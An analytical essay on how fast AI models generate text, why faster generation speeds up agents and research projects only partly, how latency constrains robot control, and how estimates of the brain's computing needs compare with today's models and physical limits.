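VentureBeat reports that the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second from a trillion-parameter Kimi model on Cerebras hardware, 6.7 times faster than the next-fastest provider, which used graphics chips. A coding request with 10,000 tokens of input took 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the official Kimi service. These measurements confirm that the hardware is fast, but they would not show whether a provider had rounded or shortened the model without saying so.

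A small loss of quality would be hard to detect from benchmark scores. If a model gets half of 2,500 questions right, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a real loss of two points could be mistaken for chance. The companies that run these models could easily do a more sensitive test by giving both versions the same text and comparing the probabilities they assign to each next token. Rounding would cause tiny differences throughout, whereas a change to the model should cause larger ones.

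Xiaomi goes further and claims that at 1,000 tokens a second, speed "begins to transmute into intelligence", because a model can run dozens of lines of reasoning and check them in the time it once took to produce one answer. The improvement would come from the extra computation, which doesn't require a faster model when the lines of reasoning are independent. In the batching table, running 16 conversations at once slows each by less than a quarter, so a slower service could run 16 attempts side by side in only slightly more time than one. Extra speed is more useful for steps that must happen in order, such as writing a program, testing it and then fixing the errors.

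### When the rest of the task takes longer

An AI agent calls a model, waits for a tool such as a search engine or a test program, and then calls the model again. A model that writes 14 times faster doesn't finish a task 14 times sooner, because the agent still has to wait for its tools. According to Journal du Net, the delays add up because each call has to wait for the one before it. It also quotes Nat Ives of Nvidia as saying that an agent's speed depends on where its tools are and how it reaches them.

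The speed-up that Cerebras reports on GDP-Val lets us estimate these other delays. If a fraction f of the original time went on work that is now 14 times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/14).

The speed-up equals 5.6 when f is about 0.88. In a task that used to take an hour, the model's output would have taken 53 minutes and everything else 7. With Ultrafast the task takes about 11 minutes, and the 7 minutes of other work make up most of the total. Even an infinitely fast model would raise the speed-up only to 8.7. The estimate assumes that the model ran at its full advertised speed, so the true share of other work may be smaller.

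A person working with the model can be the slowest part of the process. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. It expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in one working day, but a faster model helps only if the experiments also finish quickly enough.

### Robots and vehicles

A robot has to send commands to its motors whether or not its model has finished computing. Setting an arm's next position may require tens of commands a second, while controlling the force of a motor can require about a thousand. At 50 commands a second, the robot has 20 milliseconds to compute each one.

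Memory bandwidth severely limits the speed of a model running on a robot, because the robot's computer serves only one user and can't spread each reading of the weights across several. The computer also has to run on limited power. If it reads 270 GB a second and its model has 6 GB of active weights, each pass takes at least 22 milliseconds. A command of seven tokens, one for each joint of an arm, then takes at least 156 milliseconds, so the robot can issue only about six commands a second.

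One remedy is to split the system into a slow part and a fast part. A large model processes the camera images and instructions a few times a second and passes a goal to a small network, which turns the goal and the latest sensor readings into commands. If the small network has 80 MB of weights, the same computer can read them in 0.3 milliseconds, easily fast enough for 200 commands a second. Running the large model at that rate, even with a single pass per command, would require reading 1.2 TB of weights a second. The design resembles AgileThinker, which paired a slow planner with a fast reactive model in games, and has the same weakness: the fast part keeps using an old goal until the slow part supplies a new one.

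The large model can also plan a series of commands at once. Suppose it needs 150 milliseconds to produce the next 50 commands, which cover one second. If the robot carries out half of them and then stops while the model computes the next series, it stands still for 23% of the time. The robot can avoid the pauses if the model computes the next series while the robot is moving, but then the new plan is based on an image that is 150 milliseconds old. The robot carries out about eight commands in that time, so it has to skip the first eight in the new plan.

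That can cause a jerk. If the old plan took the arm to the left of a cup and the new one goes to the right, the arm changes direction abruptly at the switch. The model can prevent this if it is given the eight commands the robot will carry out in the meantime and plans from where they end. Ramstedt and Pal's agent did the same with a single pending action.

The pending commands don't show what the rest of the world will do. An object moving at one metre a second travels 15 centimetres during a 150-millisecond delay, or 1.5 centimetres if the model is ten times faster. The robot can predict a rolling ball's movement quite well, but not a child's. It can get newer information about events it couldn't predict only if the delay is shorter.

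A car could send its camera images to a faster machine in a data centre, but the connection would add a variable delay and might fail. The commercial fast modes aren't built for hard deadlines either. Anthropic's coding tool falls back to standard speed when a user reaches the fast-mode limit, and OpenAI may do the same when a customer's traffic rises too quickly. A programmer would then wait longer, but a car needs its braking decision on time even in the worst case.

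Xiaomi suggests that its fast model could enter "millisecond-level" cycles of thinking and responding, and mentions trading, fraud prevention and surgical assistance. At 1,000 tokens a second, a model generates one token per millisecond, so a 500-token chain of thought takes half a second.

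## The hardware for human pace, and what running faster adds

A model that writes 1,000 tokens a second is much faster than any human typist, but we can't infer from its writing speed how much hardware a machine needs to think at human pace. Published estimates of the hardware needed differ by many orders of magnitude, and some researchers doubt that hardware was ever the main obstacle.

### Estimates based on the brain

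In 1950, Turing worried more about storage than speed. He gave estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits and leaned toward the low end. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ (125 megabytes) to play his imitation game well, at least against a blind man. That was half his figure for the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Although he had framed his question around a computer with a "suitably" increased speed, he thought the machines of his day were probably fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He saw programming as the remaining problem and estimated that, at his own pace, it would take sixty people fifty years.

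The brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells working at the same time, while Turing's computers did one operation after another. A part that is a thousand times faster than a nerve cell can do the work of a thousand cells, one after another, but that is only a tiny fraction of the brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that it detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

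10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹

instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole of it. An earlier version of the calculation, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled up by the number of neurons instead and gave 10¹³.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer doing 3 × 10¹² instructions a second. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so a machine ten times faster or slower would have fitted the theory about as well.

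Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain. He gives most weight to counting the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or connections, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He expects the processes that determine when neurons fire, and the changes involved in learning, to fit within the same range.

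| Method | Operations a second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up Moravec's retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling up image recognition in the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing communication in brains and computers | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| What 20 watts of power could support | about 10²¹, as a rough ceiling |

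The two retina estimates are far apart because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. The neural networks capture more of these functions, but they may use many more operations than necessary.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%. He compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge but not the minimum needed.

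Today's models suggest that far fewer operations are enough for some tasks. Suppose a model performs 10¹¹ operations per token, as in the previous section's example, and writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a good student ten minutes. It uses 10¹⁵ operations in total. By Carlsmith's figure, the student's brain performs 6 × 10¹⁷ in that time, or 600 times as many. The brain is also seeing, controlling a body and forming memories, so the comparison shows only that a machine can solve this kind of problem with far fewer operations, not that it could do everything a person does.

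### Whether old computers were fast enough

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that, in his opinion, the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people, he took this as proof that its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was chess programs, which in his view substituted computation for understanding.

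According to Moravec, a medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million bytes of memory and did a million calculations a second. If McCarthy was right, a good enough program needs about a billionth of Carlsmith's figure for operations per second.

Chess gives McCarthy some support. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a forum post, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as saying that superhuman chess takes a much smaller brain than an insect's. The post describes this as plausible, because a chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has around a billion synapses.

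The history of Go is harder to interpret. McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and blamed it on missing ideas, such as how to divide a position into parts. New ideas did solve the problem, but the ones that worked were ways of using a lot of computation to learn.

Language models are further from what McCarthy hoped for. Even a small one with four billion parameters performs about 8 × 10⁹ operations per token. The computer of 1980 would need over two hours for each token, and one from 1950, at a few thousand operations a second, would need about a month. The programs we have would therefore be too slow on the computers McCarthy had in mind. His view still lacks a working example, but this doesn't refute it, because he was talking about a program that nobody has written.

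Yudkowsky goes further in a conversation that the forum post quotes. He guesses that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, perhaps with poorer motor control, though he adds "or maybe not, I don't know". He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could do it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

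One objection is that a 286 is too slow to process video. A fast version ran at 12.5 million clock cycles a second. A simple filter that does nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel takes about 180 cycles per pixel, or 1.1 seconds for a single picture of 320 by 240 pixels. A thrown ball would land before the chip had filtered three pictures. But a cleverer program could find the ball by checking one pixel in sixteen, then look only at that part of the picture, which takes less than a tenth of a second. McCarthy and Yudkowsky have this sort of saving in mind, and it weakens the argument from speed. The post's author raises another objection, that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, probably too little to hold what a person knows.

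### A slow mind and a small memory

Suppose a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations for each second of human thought. A machine that does 10⁹ operations a second then takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to think what a person thinks in one second. A task that takes a person ten minutes takes the machine about 19 years. The next table shows how much these times depend on the estimate of operations needed. Its last column is for a machine that does 10¹⁴ operations a second, slightly more than the forum post's figure for a gaming graphics card on sale in January 2023.

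| Operations a human second needs | One human second at 10⁹ a second | Ten-minute task at 10⁹ a second | Ten-minute task at 10¹⁴ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2.8 hours | 69 days | 1 minute |
| 10¹⁵ | 11.6 days | 19 years | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.2 years | 1,900 years | 6.9 days |

One participant in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* notes that ordinary computers in 1997 could match the best human chess players only with orders of magnitude more time to think.

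The card in the last column bears out Moravec's forecast that cheap machines would reach his 10¹⁴ in the 2020s. But strong AI need not arrive when the hardware does. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay in dialogue form, uses this point to criticize the whole method of forecasting AI from hardware. In it, an imagined Moravec reasons from his older figure of 10¹³ to strong AI in about 2010.

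Memory is a harder limit than speed, because recomputing can't replace everything a program might have to discard. A program can multiply two numbers again, but it can't work out a friend's telephone number. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* gives the example of the Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. A vocabulary of 20,000 words, at six letters each, takes up 120 kilobytes without any definitions. Compression can reduce this, but only down to the information the words contain. A disk can also substitute for memory if the user is willing to wait, so the strict limit is total storage of every kind.

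Nobody knows how much memory a human mind needs. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* originally estimated that an adult has learned at most 10 gigabytes of information, mainly by comparing part of the cortex with a language model with similar knowledge. As a check, permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to about 10 gigabytes. The author later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes because of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who is supposed to have memorised at least 9,000 books.

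*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC from early 2023 would be enough to run a human-level mind at human speed, and keeps that estimate after the correction. Yet the original argument assumed 16 gigabytes of memory, which would hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge but not 100. A commenter raises the further problem that the brain's operations are very sparse (only a few of its connections are active at any moment), and graphics chips work differently. If a program had to fetch a separate byte for each of 10¹⁴ signals a second, a card that reads 10¹² bytes a second would run 100 times slower than a person, even though its arithmetic could almost keep up. The claim therefore depends on finding an algorithm that stores and looks up knowledge more compactly than the brain does.

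### The cost of learning

All these figures are for running a mind that already exists. Creating one takes a separate and usually much larger amount of computation. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate human lifetime learning at 10²⁴ operations, which a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs in about 30 years. The machine that does 10⁹ a second would need 32 million years to do the same learning. A very old computer might therefore be able to run an existing mind but be far too slow to create one.

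AI systems have so far needed more training than people do. Before GPT-6 existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime. The forum post compares the computation needed for training with the computation needed for use. A person's first 20 years take about 20 times as much computation as one year of adult work, but Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AI. The post's author has no good explanation for the gap.

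In return, developers have to do the training only once. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the ones inside them, and then copy the result into each robot. People can't copy an education, so every engineer has to spend years acquiring one.

### Thinking faster than a person

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. He suggests a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or about 20 working years. Such a mind needs 10,000 times as many operations a second as the same mind at human pace, but no more memory.

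By the invariance argument, a faster machine would reach no conclusion that a slower version couldn't reach with the same information and enough time. But no human researcher can work on a proof for 1,000 years, and someone who tried would forget the early steps. A fast machine with a reliable memory could finish such a proof in five weeks. So in practice, speed alone could let a machine solve problems that no individual person would.

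*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why comparing clock speeds with neuron firing rates is a misleading way to argue that machines are already in this position. People often make this argument because a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second and neurons fire at most about 100 times. On the graphics chips of 2024, a large matrix multiplication took at least 100 microseconds to run efficiently, and a typical language model needed about 200 of them in a row for each token. Each token therefore took at least 20 milliseconds, or about 20 million clock ticks, which limited the model to about 50 tokens a second.

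The essay concludes that the models of the time didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, but this is less clear now. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes its 10,000-token solution to the ten-minute problem in 200 seconds, three times faster than the student. At the 750 tokens a second that Cerebras reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same solution would take about 13 seconds, 45 times faster than the student. Chip clock rates rose far less than that. Most of the improvement came from moving data less and organising the work differently, which supports the essay's argument that clock rates are the wrong measure.

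A model that writes quickly can still be slow to react. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay from the robot maker 1X, notes that large language models in 2025 took about half a second to begin an answer, while people decide where to look and put their hands about ten times a second.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. A good typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English adds about one bit because the earlier ones make it fairly predictable. If a four-character token carries four bits, a model that writes 750 tokens a second produces 3,000 bits a second, 300 times the typist's rate.

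We can infer little about the quality of thought from that ratio. A grandmaster who considers a move for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits. The low human rate matters more when a fast machine has to work with people. If a manager can explain what she wants at only 10 bits a second, a machine that thinks 300 times faster will spend most of the conversation waiting.

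### When thinking is only part of the job

The previous section's formula for AI agents is a case of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up as 1 / (1 − f + f/s). The law also applies to whole projects, where f is the share of time spent thinking and s is the speed-up of the thinking. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 60 are thinking and 40 are waiting for experiments, deliveries and other people. If the thinking runs 100 times faster, it takes 0.6 days and the whole project takes 40.6, which is 2.46 times faster.

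| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The project that is 60% thinking gets almost all of its benefit from the first tenfold increase in speed. A mathematician whose work is 95% thinking gains a lot more from a second tenfold increase than that project does.

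The law assumes that the rest of the project stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. A fast thinker has time to plan each experiment more carefully. If a thinker at 100 times human speed did ten times as much thinking, and this cut the waiting from 40 days to 20, the thinking would take 6 days and the whole project 26, an overall speedup of 3.8 times. But planning can't shorten some waits, such as a five-year follow-up of patients.

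Evidence from 2026 fits the general pattern. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If we treat these increases as a 2.8-fold speedup in coding and a 1.3-fold speedup in the whole job, Amdahl's law implies that coding was about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise output by only 56%. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own research. If AI had made part of that research instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, a pace below double would mean that part was less than half of the work.

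Neither finding isolates the effect of speed. Programmers with AI tools may write different code, try more things or make more small changes, and the models were getting better as well as faster. An increase in activity doesn't show that the same work was done sooner, so the 36% is only an illustration. Releases and downloads also depend on what users want and have time for. A cleaner test would be to give similar teams the same model at two speeds and compare how long their projects take.

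### Limits set by heat and light

Energy limits how fast a machine can run. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information, which at ordinary temperatures allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume that an arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, so a conventional chip could do at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips do about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million.

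On today's chips, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to run at human pace would use 100 watts, compared with about 20 for the brain. Running it a million times faster would take 100 megawatts. At Landauer's limit, the same speed would take about 33 watts. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use even less.

In what they call a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues also estimate the total room for growth in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. They think software could improve by a factor of about 10¹³. Chips could improve about a hundredfold with present technology, and by a factor of about 10⁶ if they approached Landauer's limit. Building more chips could multiply effective compute by 10⁵ with the energy available on Earth, and by a further 10⁹ with all the energy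 of the sun.

The software figure is the least certain. It starts from the assumed gap of 10⁵ between GPT-6 and human learning, then multiplies that by between 10⁴ and 10¹² for ways a machine could learn better than a person. Most of the potential improvement is also in things other than speed. Better training methods mainly reduce the resources needed to create a mind, and more chips allow more minds to run at once, but neither necessarily makes an individual mind think faster.

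The pace of a single mind depends on how quickly one step can follow another, which is limited by the speed of light. In the discussion of the clock-speed essay, one participant proposes a chip with a separate arithmetic unit for every connection in a brain-sized network. Another replies that 10¹⁵ such units would cover about two square kilometres, and that light can cross one kilometre only about 300,000 times a second. Dividing the chip into small parts with their own clocks would let each part run faster, but a signal would take just as long to cross the whole chip.

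A smaller machine can run faster before the speed of light limits it. If each token takes 200 sequential steps and a signal has to travel one metre between steps, light needs about 0.67 microseconds per token, which limits the model to 1.5 million tokens a second. That is 2,000 times the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware. Going faster would require a more compact machine or a model with fewer sequential steps.
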